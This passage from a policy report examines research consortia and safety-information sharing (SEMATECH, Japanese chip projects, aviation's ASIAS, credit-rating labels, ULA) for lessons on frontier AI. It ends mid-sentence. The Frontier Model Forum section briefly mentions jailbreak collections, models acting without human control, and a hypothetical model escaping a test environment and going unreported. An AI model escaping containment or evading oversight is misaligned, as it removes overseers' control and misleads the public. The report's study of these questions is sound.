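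Irwin and Klenow collected accounts for 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993. The sample includes only six of SEMATECH's original fourteen members, because chips were not the main business of companies like IBM. They compared research spending as a share of sales between members and non-members, adjusting for each firm's usual level, its age, its spending in the previous year and the industry's ups and downs. Membership was associated with a drop in that share of between one and two percentage points. In 1991 the members in the sample spent 10.6 percent of their sales on research, and Irwin and Klenow estimated that they would have spent 12 percent without SEMATECH. The difference is about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the whole sample's research spending.

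A consortium with a budget of $200 million could save its members $300 million because one joint experiment can replace an experiment at every member company. If fourteen equal members each pay a dollar and the government matches them, each can use $28 of joint research. On Irwin and Klenow's formula, a member that paid 1 percent of its sales in dues and cut its total research spending by 1.4 percent of sales must have cut its own research by 2.4 percent of sales. Joint research could therefore save a member money even though each dollar of it was worth only about nine cents of in-house research to that member.

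Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured sharing over commitment, and that sharing does not justify a subsidy, since companies already have an incentive to save money. Their other results were much less clear. Members' profits rose relative to other firms' by five to seven percentage points as a share of sales, but by less as a share of assets. They found no reliable effect on investment or productivity. They also warned against crediting SEMATECH with the revival of the American industry, which coincided with a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

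Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. One coefficient, printed as −1.04 percentage points, should have been about −0.01, although the estimate beside it, which gives large firms more weight, held up at −1.53. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design chips. When they added 46 firms and five more years of data, the estimates became less stable, although more data would normally make them more precise. Flamm and Wang concluded only that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

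They also rejected the reasoning. As the top row of the table above shows, companies that commit to a joint budget will do less research when spillovers are low, so a fall in spending does not rule out such a commitment. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies must each finish the same three preliminary projects before starting on a product of their own, and neither product is worth the total cost. If they split the preliminary work, both products may become worthwhile, and research would then increase even though no knowledge spills over. Even a perfect estimate of spending would therefore not settle whether the subsidy is justified.

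Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, asked SEMATECH's member companies what a sample of its projects completed by April 1993 had been worth to them, and calculated a rate of return on the members' money. The companies had never kept consistent records of these benefits, and the study counted a benefit as zero when a company would not guess. The result therefore probably understates what members gained, and it leaves out gains to anyone else. Intel made a bolder estimate, that it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year.

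The remaining members paid more after the public money ended in 1996 than they had before, which is better evidence than any of these estimates. They evidently thought the work was worth its full price. That doesn't show that they would have started without the subsidy in 1987, when their engineers were locking their file cabinets.

Flamm and Wang describe John Horrigan's study of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialist chipmakers such as Intel gained little. Some firms outside the consortium seem to have gained too. If investors judged correctly, a good part of the benefit went to buyers of chips, as one would expect where chipmakers compete on price. SEMATECH's rules were designed to concentrate capability among its members, but the results seem to have spread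 anyway, after a delay.

### Japan's VLSI project

SEMATECH's founders were partly copying Japan. From 1976 to 1980, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored a project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means fitting far more components onto a chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. MITI wanted them to match IBM's next generation of computers. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) puts the public contribution at 30 billion yen, with the companies paying an equal amount. MITI's successor, METI, gives a total of 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion.

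Researchers from the five companies and a state laboratory shared a laboratory on NEC's premises. The organisers built a separate entrance and dining room to keep NEC from benefiting as host. The researchers concentrated on methods of drawing very fine patterns on silicon and on the quality of the silicon, which all five companies needed to understand but which did not determine whose chips would sell.

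Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988, according to METI, and sales of products that used the project's results exceeded 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips, and Intel and others stopped making them. On these figures, the project looks like one of the most successful public investments in computing history.

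But Japanese producers had already narrowed the gap with the world leaders considerably by 1976, partly because of earlier government policies, as Fransman (2009) notes in *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*. The five companies were also large electrical manufacturers that could pay for new chip factories with profits from other products. Sigurdson cites this and their quality control as important reasons for their success. The project's researchers also wrongly expected to need electron beams to draw the patterns by the 1980s, but ordinary optical methods kept improving.

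Some company insiders told Sigurdson that the project had not succeeded at all, or had helped only the equipment makers, which were not members. Canon and Nikon were paid for what they delivered, but they had no right to the results and took no part in the discussions. Nikon introduced its machine for printing patterns on silicon in 1980 and Canon followed in 1983, and together they displaced GCA, an American company that had held about 90 percent of the market. The membership rules concentrated the research results in five companies, while the equipment orders spread some of the capability to suppliers outside the project.

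Sharp and Matsushita, which made consumer electronics, neither joined the project nor supplied it, because it was about large computers. Insiders argued that their absence hurt Japan as a whole, because nobody in the joint laboratory advocated for work on microprocessors and other logic chips. When personal computers became popular, American firms were strong in those chips and Japanese firms were strong in memory, where Korean and Taiwanese competitors soon undercut them.

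### Why the later Japanese chip consortia disappointed

Japan tried the same method again from the mid-1990s, setting up about a dozen new chip consortia over the next decade. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) examines why they achieved so little. One of them, ASET, produced 1,288 technical disclosures and 246 patent applications, but the industry paid them little attention.

Fujimura's explanation is technical. In the late 1970s, the smallest pattern that a company could make depended almost entirely on one kind of machine, so researchers could improve the machine without worrying about the rest of the factory. By the 1990s, every material and process affected the others. Copper wiring, for instance, required the chipmaker, the insulating-material supplier and the polishing-equipment maker to adjust their work to each other. Yet the consortia divided this work between them.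 Two of them, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building but met mainly at open seminars, and they ran nearly the same research on new insulating materials, which is the kind of duplication that joint research is supposed to remove.

An engineer at Selete told Fujimura that the top companies were ahead of the consortium and would use its processes only if their own failed, but that "the companies in the secondary tier will use our processes." The joint work gave the leaders a fallback and helped the others catch up. This is nearly the opposite of the concentration that critics of consortia fear, although the second-tier companies were members, and outsiders benefited less.

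### Evidence from many consortia

A single consortium can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its design, so Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, studied many at once. They found that companies that joined government-sponsored consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it, whereas Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH members spent less. In the two-firm model, this difference could mean that spillovers were higher in the Japanese consortia, but the comparison is loose because the studies used different data and methods.

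In a second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara examined which consortia did best. They had usable data on about 145 that began between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents, and the economists counted each member's patent applications in those classes before, during and after the project. They compared members with similar companies that had not joined.

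The estimated benefit depends heavily on the comparison. In the simplest one, members had roughly 60 percent more patents in the relevant classes than non-members, after adjusting for their earlier patenting and their budgets. But that gap already existed in the year the consortium began, before joint research could have produced much. Companies probably joined consortia in areas they were about to enter anyway. The most reliable estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which removes each company's fixed characteristics, and it is a modest gain of about 5 percent. The think tank ITIF's *Japanese Firms Increased Their Productivity in Robot Technology R&D* (2019) reports a larger gain, 13 percent, from a later study of Japanese robot consortia.

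Some kinds of consortium did better than others:

- Members with similar patent portfolios gained more. On a scale of similarity from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.2 went with roughly a quarter more patents.
- Members that sold competing products seemed to gain less, as theory predicts, but the effect disappeared in the strictest test.
- Basic research produced better results than applied research. This finding rests on a survey of research managers that covered 53 consortia.
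- The size of the budget hardly mattered. In one comparison, doubling it went with only about 2 percent more patents.

Branstetter and Sakakibara concluded that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, though they acknowledged that they might have measured budgets poorly. Their evidence suggests that the best partners work on the same science but sell different products. Frontier AI developers meet only the first condition, because they sell nearly the same product.

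The government required many of the consortia to own the patents from their joint research. Members' patenting levelled off or fell as projects neared their end, then rose sharply once they were over. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until they could claim them alone. If so, an agreement to share results can lead companies to delay revealing a discovery without making them share it.

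Non-members' patents in the same areas also rose after a consortium started. Knowledge may have leaked to them, or the government may have chosen promising fields. Either way, the patent data show no sign that the typical Japanese consortium shut other capable companies out of a technology.

### Two computing projects that missed their aims

Governments have also encouraged joint research closer to AI. In 1982 MITI launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme with Japan's main computer companies to build machines that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. The researchers built working prototypes with many processors, but hardly anyone bought the specialised machines, as ordinary computers became faster and cheaper.

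American companies responded by founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which they mostly paid for themselves. The federal government helped mainly by relaxing antitrust law. MCC researched computer design, software and AI, but it never gave its members the lead in computing that its founders wanted, and it closed in 2000.

Both projects chose long-range goals, as the evidence on basic research would recommend, but they show a different weakness. A joint programme commits many companies to one idea of the future, so they all share the mistake if that idea is wrong. The VLSI researchers survived a similar mistake about electron beams because the rest of their work was useful whichever method chipmakers adopted. This is an argument for AI companies to pool work that would be useful on any route to a safe model, such as tests for dangerous abilities, rather than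 research on a single route.

### Safety research and capability research

If cooperation increases research only when spillovers are high, joint work on AI safety looks promising to the extent that safety research spills over more than capability research. There are good reasons to think it does. In a correction to their original article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) pointed out that generic, early-stage results are harder for a company to keep to itself than specific product development. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is generic because it works on any company's model. A company also gains little by keeping such a test secret, since outsiders won't be convinced by a result they can't examine. And when one developer avoids an accident, its rivals avoid the regulation and public anger that would have followed, even if they learned nothing from that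 developer.

But plenty of safety work is also product work. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions reliably, so a developer may prefer to keep its methods private. Some safeguards only suit the model they were built for, and publishing the details of others could help attackers. Capability research also leaks, perhaps as much as safety research does, through papers, employees who change jobs, and rivals who train their models on a competitor's output. Arguments from the nature of the work can't settle whether β is above 1/2 for either kind of research.

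The answer matters most to people who want AI development to slow down. If spillovers are high for both kinds of research, a consortium with a broad remit would lead to more of both. If they are low for capability research, companies that planned it together would do less of it, as in the top row of the table. Some people would welcome that for safety reasons, but the companies would be cutting back to protect their profits.

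In the case histories, joint research also tends to help followers more than leaders. This is mostly good for safety, since a weak developer can release a dangerous model as easily as a strong one, and a leader loses little by teaching weaker developers how to test. A shared programme on capability could bring more companies to the frontier. The Genesis Mission Consortium, where companies provide tools to scientists, has so far asked those companies for little of the knowledge that would help others catch up.

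The model also fits AI badly in several respects, and they don't all point the same way.

The model is too optimistic about cooperation on safety research because its firms do research to cut costs and sell more. The people who benefit most from safety research may not be customers of any AI company, in which case protecting them adds nothing to any company's profits, whether the companies plan alone or together. Cooperation could raise safety research by 80 percent, as it does in the model at β = 0.8, and still leave far too little of it.

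The simple formula also assumes that firms gain nothing by being first. Flamm and Wang mention that companies racing for a patent can spend too much on research, because each wants the whole prize. Frontier AI is partly a race of this kind, so joint capability research could reduce waste even where the formula predicts that the partners would spend more.

The model treats joint research as a replacement for a company's own research, but real companies do both. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a model in which companies do both and the two kinds of research strengthen each other, because what partners learn together makes their private work more productive. If AI research works this way, a consortium's effects will be hard to confine to safety. Engineers who better understand why a model misbehaves may also learn how to make it more capable.

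Finally, a rival in the model can use shared results at once, but an AI company that receives a rival's best training methods still needs enough chips and electricity to apply them, just as Japan's memory makers needed money for factories. Sharing capability research would therefore spread capability mostly among companies that are already large. A test for dangerous behaviour costs far less to run than a frontier model costs to train, so small developers could use shared safety research too, provided that the consortium gives them access.

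## What rivals share and what they withhold

The model of two rival firms uses a single number, β, for everything that passes from one firm to the other, but real companies share some kinds of information more readily than others. An engineer who would never describe next year's product to a competitor may still call them to warn of a break-in. So whether government backing leads rivals to share more depends on what the government wants them to share.

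### Four kinds of information

A trade secret, such as the recipe for a chip process or the mix of data used to train an AI model, is valuable because rivals lack it. A company that shares one loses its advantage over the rivals who receive it, so it will usually want payment or an equally good secret in return. Customers may benefit from the stronger competition, at least until companies stop pursuing discoveries they can't keep to themselves. SEMATECH addressed this weaker incentive by withholding its results from outsiders for a time.

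Practical know-how is the skill of getting something to work, such as keeping thousands of chips running through a long training run. Engineers write little of it down, so it spreads mainly when people work side by side. Followers gain more from this than leaders, who also give up their best staff's time.

Reports of accidents and near misses (events that could easily have become accidents) let other companies learn from a mistake without making it. The public gains most. The company that reports loses little to its rivals. When an airline reports a near miss on a runway, for example, its rivals learn nothing about its fares. But a regulator may fine the airline, passengers may sue it, and the pilot may lose their licence.

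Warnings about outside threats, such as a group of hackers, help every company the hackers might attack next, and the attackers lose the most. The company that gives the warning takes a risk, since it may reveal a weakness of its own, and a leak could tell the attackers what their victims know.

Removing the names from an accident report spares the reporter most of the harm of sharing it, and others can still learn from the accident. But the owner of a trade secret loses just as much by sharing it anonymously. A government that offers confidentiality and leniency should therefore expect more accident reports but few trade secrets. Commercial aviation has tried this approach on a large scale.

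### How airlines share near misses

Two American airliners crashed in 1996, killing 340 people. A White House commission then told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent within a decade. In 1997 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies what causes accidents and agrees on remedies that airlines adopt voluntarily. Ten years later they added a shared database, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system. According to ASIAS, seven airlines signed up at the start, and more than 220 operators of all kinds have now joined.

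The confidential data that airlines contribute consists mainly of flight-recorder measurements, such as speed and altitude, and employees' reports of their own mistakes. By January 2013 the FAA's data-sharing system had data from over nine million flights and more than 136,000 employee reports, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

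Each airline removes its own name and those of its crews before submitting data to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research centre for the FAA. MITRE combines the data with public records. A board of officials, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations must approve every study. MITRE privately shows each airline its own record beside the average for similar airlines. That comparison is a good reason to join, and so is the size of the database. *Safety Data Sharing*, a guide from the business-aviation association NBAA, points out that many operators fly too little to see their own risks clearly.

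Anonymity in the database would do little good if pilots were afraid to write the reports. Under the self-reporting programme, the FAA and the airline agree not to punish employees for what they disclose, but *Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) excludes intentional recklessness, flagrant violations and refusal to fix a problem from the agency's lenient approach. It also describes a crew that landed on a taxiway by mistake in 2017 and reported it. The crew said they had seen only the taxiway lights, and investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A crew that feared losing its licences might have kept quiet, and the next crew could have made the same mistake.

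According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, American and Delta once left the programme because they were worried about pilots being punished, and some employees had mistaken the programme for an amnesty.

The drawback of this trust is that the FAA's own inspectors can't use most of the data. In the 2013 audit, only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential part of the system. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew the system, 74 percent believed that national trends from it would improve their work. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2013) that airlines would not share the information unless it was kept secret. Eight years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to the national trends. The reason is unclear, since a trend across dozens of airlines doesn't reveal which airlines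 the data came from.

### What the fall in deaths can show

The risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. A careful 2018 account by the FAA credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) along with new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". CAST often gets all the credit, including from a MITRE official and in an FAA article published by the road-safety agency NHTSA (2016).

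These causes are hard to separate. Nearly every large airline took part, so there is no good comparison group. The effort also began soon after an unusually bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. Fatal crashes are so rare that a handful can change the rate substantially.

The database deserves even less of the credit than CAST does, because it began only in October 2007, when CAST was already announcing the 83 percent figure. Five of the 76 safety measures CAST had adopted by 2013 came from the confidential data. The database later became more useful, and by 2018, according to the FAA, CAST had based its latest 22 measures on information from it.

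Small results are easier to attribute. Airliners carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Pilots reported that it often went off falsely, and crews were learning to ignore it. Analysts used the shared data to find what triggered the false alarms, CAST agreed on remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. A single airline would have struggled to discover that the false alarms clustered in certain places rather than coming from a fault in its own aircraft.

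### When nobody acts on the data

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The data had shown the danger for years. According to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings presented in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), airplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within 500 feet of each other more than five times a month on average since 2018.

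Several databases held parts of this record, and some of their owners had never used them to track close encounters. Collision alarms sounded in airliners about 15 times a month, but helicopter operators did not know that their own aircraft had triggered them. The Army's reporting system contained no reports of near misses there. The FAA requires airlines to share hazards with others, but its guidance for its own air traffic branch did not require this. Staff in that branch also feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

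*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists the lack of proactive data sharing among the safety issues. But the FAA already had much of the information. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told FlightGlobal that the FAA could have used the voluntary reports at any time. Collecting reports from rivals, however many, is of little use unless someone has the job of looking for patterns and the power to act on them, so an AI consortium would need to do more than store reports.

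### Compartments

Around Washington, warnings went up to the people who kept the databases but seldom reached the crews who needed them. Governments often restrict information this way on purpose in secret projects. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, had a rule that people should know only what their jobs required. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran plants for the project with public money. Information went up to Groves's office, but most staff at one site could not discuss their work with staff at another.

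This secrecy nearly caused an accident. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how a colleague from the Los Alamos laboratory visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which was producing uranium for the bomb. Workers there were storing uranium solutions without knowing the danger, because government rules had kept them apart from the people who understood it, though both groups worked for the same government. Officers knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe, but far less uranium can start a chain reaction in water. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, despite the Army's initial reluctance, and the plant changed its procedures.

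Groves had a real reason for his rule. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, worked at Los Alamos, where scientists had won more freedom to talk to each other than people elsewhere in the project.

The benchmarks for AI models under Executive Order 14409 are classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the models can do, but if it also stops testers from explaining why a model failed, another developer could make the same mistake.

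### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers share information with each other mainly through the privately funded Frontier Model Forum. When it launched in July 2023, its founders asked it to set up secure ways of sharing information about risks. Its members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. By then Amazon and Meta had joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six signed. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), named the same six in testimony to Congress in June 2026. The six do not include xAI or Nvidia, which both take part in the September accord.

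Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or steal it, along with clues to who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human control.

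Much of this is warning about outsiders, which companies lose least by sharing. Capabilities of concern are more sensitive. A developer that reports a new dangerous ability also reveals how advanced its research is, and knowing a rival's progress can make a race worse. Accidents have no category of their own. If a model broke out of a test environment, its developer could report this as a flaw or as a dangerous capability, but the agreement is voluntary, so it could also say nothing.

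There is little evidence of what members have done with the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and used it to improve their safeguards. It doesn't give the number of reports or an example of harm that a warning prevented. One participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, observed that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

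The best-known example of rivals sharing information concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum* cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies. Copied models may lack the original's safeguards, so there is a safety reason to stop them. They also take customers from all three companies, so commercial interest alone would explain the cooperation.

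The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also called for clearer legal protections in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Even if a private body promises its members confidentiality, a court can still order them to hand over what they know.

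### The vulnerability clearinghouse

AI models can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for these flaws, now called Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on 14 July and announced that the programme was already taking in reports and deciding which were most urgent.

*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, describes how Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI tools have found, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Gold Eagle then passes some of them to an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University, where coordinators work with the software's maker on a repair. People can sometimes report flaws to the university's system anonymously. Like MITRE in aviation, the university institute that runs the system is a federally funded research centre that must stay free of conflicts of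 interest and generally may not compete with private companies.

Many details were missing at the launch. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) asked which AI developers would take part, which operators would see the findings, and how long participants would know about a flaw before everyone else. That delay matters commercially as well as for security. A hospital inside the programme could protect itself while one outside remained exposed without knowing it.

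Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. The consultancy Luta Security warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. It also argued that the shortage had always been of people and procedures to fix flaws, not of discoveries. If so, more sharing would mostly add to the backlog.

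Useful sharing also happens outside Gold Eagle. *Patch the Planet*, an October 2026 account by OpenAI, describes how the company led a coalition that helped repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Two security firms had independently found the same flaw, one using an OpenAI model and the other, Wiz, on its own. The coalition prepared protections before the news came out. The duplicated work supports the case for a clearinghouse. It also suggests that attackers could have found the flaw, so a slow official process would carry risks too.

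### Whether government backing gets more out of companies

Companies have their own reasons to share warnings about outside threats, as the Forum and the PHP repair suggest. Government backing could still bring in more participants, but the American record is discouraging. A 2015 law encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks with the government, and the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace Rethinking Cybersecurity Production in the Frontier Era* (2026) argues that the official system built on it has not justified Washington's enthusiasm.

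A government can protect companies from punishment when they disclose accidents, which rivals cannot do for each other. In aviation, the regulator agreed not to punish pilots who filed reports. AI developers face few specific rules, so a similar promise from a regulator would help them less. They have more to fear from lawsuits, like the one against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and from losing the government's favour.

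The 2015 law gives some protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and exempts reports from public-records requests. According to K&L Gates, it lapsed in September 2025 and Congress revived it through short extensions, the latest only to 30 September 2026. The firm also doubted whether a report sent through a university would automatically qualify. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. The law was also written for cyberattacks, so a developer reporting that its own model disobeyed instructions would have a weaker claim to protection.

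Unlike the FAA, the White House task force has paired its instruction to report incidents with a threat. The threat may get companies to report accidents that outsiders would have noticed anyway, such as a model applying for visas, but it gives them little reason to report a near miss that nobody else saw.

Most of these arrangements put outside researchers at a disadvantage. They can't see the Forum's reports or the classified benchmarks. They can report flaws to the university behind Gold Eagle, but they have weaker legal protection than companies do. They rely on a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, which a later administration could change and which doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Limiting outsiders' role matters because the members of a closed group may all overlook the same problem.

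Aviation's database is closed to most researchers too, but the public has other ways to learn what went wrong. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and publishes its findings, and government auditors were able to count how many safety measures the confidential data had produced. Aviation therefore treats near misses leniently within a system that still makes crashes public. AI has no comparable investigator. If Congress gave AI developers the same confidentiality without creating one, companies would probably tell each other more about their failures, but the public might hear less.

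## When government backing entrenches incumbents

A developer outside a government-backed group misses the information its members share with each other, and it may lose customers to them. An incumbent is entrenched only if something besides better products keeps it ahead. This is hard to check, because a company that keeps most of a market for thirty years may simply be good at its work.

The case that government backing has entrenched incumbents is stronger when several signs appear together. Few new firms enter, or those that enter stay tiny. Prices stay well above what a newcomer would charge. Some rules suit only incumbents, such as a requirement for a long record of sales to a customer that has never bought from anyone else. Market shares barely move, even after the leaders have made a serious mistake. This last sign is probably the best evidence, since product quality can't explain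 why customers stay after such a mistake.

The argument that government backing causes entrenchment needs four premises:

1. Backing gives the chosen firms a scarce advantage.
2. Outsiders can't obtain it on equal terms.
3. Customers or regulators rely on it when they decide whom to deal with.
4. The advantage outlasts the reason for granting it.

Without the last premise, the chosen firms get only a head start, as SEMATECH's members did when they could buy new equipment months before anyone else. The small chipmakers that complained about SEMATECH's dues were objecting to unequal terms. Their customers did not care who belonged to the consortium, whereas customers in the credit rating market did care which firms were chosen.

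### How a label became a barrier in credit rating

A credit rating is a company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, usually given as a grade such as AAA. In 1936 the regulator of America's national banks banned those banks from holding bonds rated below "investment grade". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, began using ratings in its own rules in 1975. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2013), the SEC accepted grades from only three companies: S&P, Moody's and Fitch.

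The SEC's rules let brokers hold less capital against safer bonds. If any firm's grade had counted, a broker could have found a friendly firm to call any bond safe, so the SEC sensibly counted only the grades of a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. But a rater needed national recognition to get the label, and it had little chance of gaining that recognition without the label, because borrowers don't like to pay for a grade that regulators ignore.

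For three decades the SEC's staff decided by letter which new credit rating agencies counted as "nationally recognized," without a published definition of the term. They approved a handful, which eventually became part of Fitch through mergers, so by the end of 2000 only the original three agencies had the designation.

Congress changed the procedure in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. The SEC must now register any rater that applies and meets the act's requirements, unless the rater lacks the money or managers to do the work with integrity. The act also bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. SEC staff (2025) state in their annual report to Congress that registration is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge a rater's quality for themselves.

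The reform came just before the raters' worst failure. They had given top grades to risky mortgage bonds, and the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis blamed them for it. Customers now had a strong reason to leave, but the big three's share of all outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 96.5 percent at the end of 2012 and 94.15 percent at the end of 2023. This suggests that customers weren't free to leave or had no alternative.

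That looks like a textbook case of entrenchment, but the total hides a lot of variation:

| Type of rating | Share of the big three, end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Government securities | 99% |
| Financial institutions | 89% |
| Corporate issuers | 86% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67% |
| Insurance companies | 59% |
| All ratings | 94% |

Government bonds make up more than three quarters of the total, and without them the big three's share drops to about 79 percent. A count of outstanding ratings also changes slowly because it includes bonds rated many years ago. The commentary site Open Banker has called on the SEC to stop measuring competition this way. Smaller raters have done well in some markets for new deals. KBRA rated 63 percent of the value of one large class of commercial-property bonds in 2023, more than Moody's or S&P did (most deals have several raters). DBRS rated 94 percent of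 new student-loan bonds in the first half of 2024. But the big three still collected 91.9 percent of the industry's revenue in 2023.

New rating agencies won business in complicated products but made almost no progress in government bonds. One explanation is that many investors wrote the big three agencies into their own rules. California's public pension fund, the largest in the country, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its programmes, according to Open Banker, and similar limits at other state funds affect over $1 trillion. Some bond indices also admit only bonds graded by named agencies. Index funds, which buy what is in the index, grew from 21 percent of the money in long-term American funds in 2011 to 43 percent in 2021. Congress could open the official list to new agencies, but thousands of private contracts still named the old ones.

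Safeguards can also burden small firms more than large ones. The SEC forbids a credit rating agency to rate a client that provides 10 percent or more of its yearly revenue, so that no client becomes too valuable to offend. S&P, with revenue of $3.3 billion, could earn more than $300 million from one client before reaching the limit, while an agency with revenue of $20 million would reach it at $2 million. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, faced this problem after a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports that the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, although it had once given KBRA a temporary exemption.

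The SEC took away Egan-Jones's right to rate government and asset-backed securities as an NRSRO in 2013, after finding that the firm had overstated its experience with them. When Egan-Jones applied again in October 2025, the SEC doubted whether it had adequate "financial and managerial resources", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026), and in August 2026 it turned the firm down. Egan-Jones responded with a plan for getting registered. The SEC may well be right, but a large firm passes a test of resources easily, while a small firm might pass only after it has won the business it is applying for.

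It is unclear how much of the concentration the label caused. Moody's, S&P and Fitch were established names long before 1975, and investors like grades they can compare across thousands of bonds, which favours a few big raters anyway. Opening up the label in 2006 may have brought only slow change because the label never mattered much, or because it mattered so much that its effects continued without it. The pension funds' lists of names support the second explanation but don't prove it, since a cautious fund might have picked the same three firms without the SEC's involvement.

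### The Pentagon's rocket monopoly

With United Launch Alliance (ULA), the government knowingly accepted a monopoly in return for reliability. In the early 2000s the Defense Department bought launches for its larger satellites from two companies, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Policy required "assured access to space", which meant the military had to be able to keep launching if one kind of rocket failed. Commercial demand for launches was lower than both companies had hoped, and the department paid their fixed costs to keep both rockets available. In May 2005 the two companies agreed to merge their rocket businesses into ULA.

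Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated the proposed merger between Boeing and Lockheed Martin for more than a year and thought it was probably illegal. In a letter to the Pentagon titled *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, Moiseyev (2006) predicted a "durable monopoly". A new rocket cost over a billion dollars and took many years to develop. The government's satellites cost about $1 billion each and took five years to build, so officials would trust them only to a company with a record of success.

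The companies claimed that the merger would save about $150 million a year in infrastructure costs, compared with subsidies of nearly $550 million. Moiseyev doubted that the government would receive much of the savings, because a monopolist has little reason to pass them on. He also pointed out that the two companies still competed on quality, even with their fixed costs covered, because the Pentagon could give more launches to whichever did better.

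The Pentagon's case rested mainly on reliability. A single failure could destroy an irreplaceable satellite and ground other launches for months while investigators looked for the cause. A combined workforce would assemble and launch more rockets each year than either company could alone, and the added practice would help prevent mistakes. Engineers could also use the best of both companies' technology in both rockets. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) says that the Pentagon thought these benefits outweighed any harm to competition, and that the commission gave the Pentagon's view "a great deal of weight".

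The FTC noted that officials had interpreted assured access to mean at least two independent providers, but the merger would leave only one provider, with two families of rockets. Having two families of rockets protects the military against a faulty engine, but not against the company raising prices or becoming careless.

The commissioners approved the merger 5–0 in October 2006, as the FTC (2006) announced, and didn't try to restore the lost competition. They attached conditions to protect everyone else:

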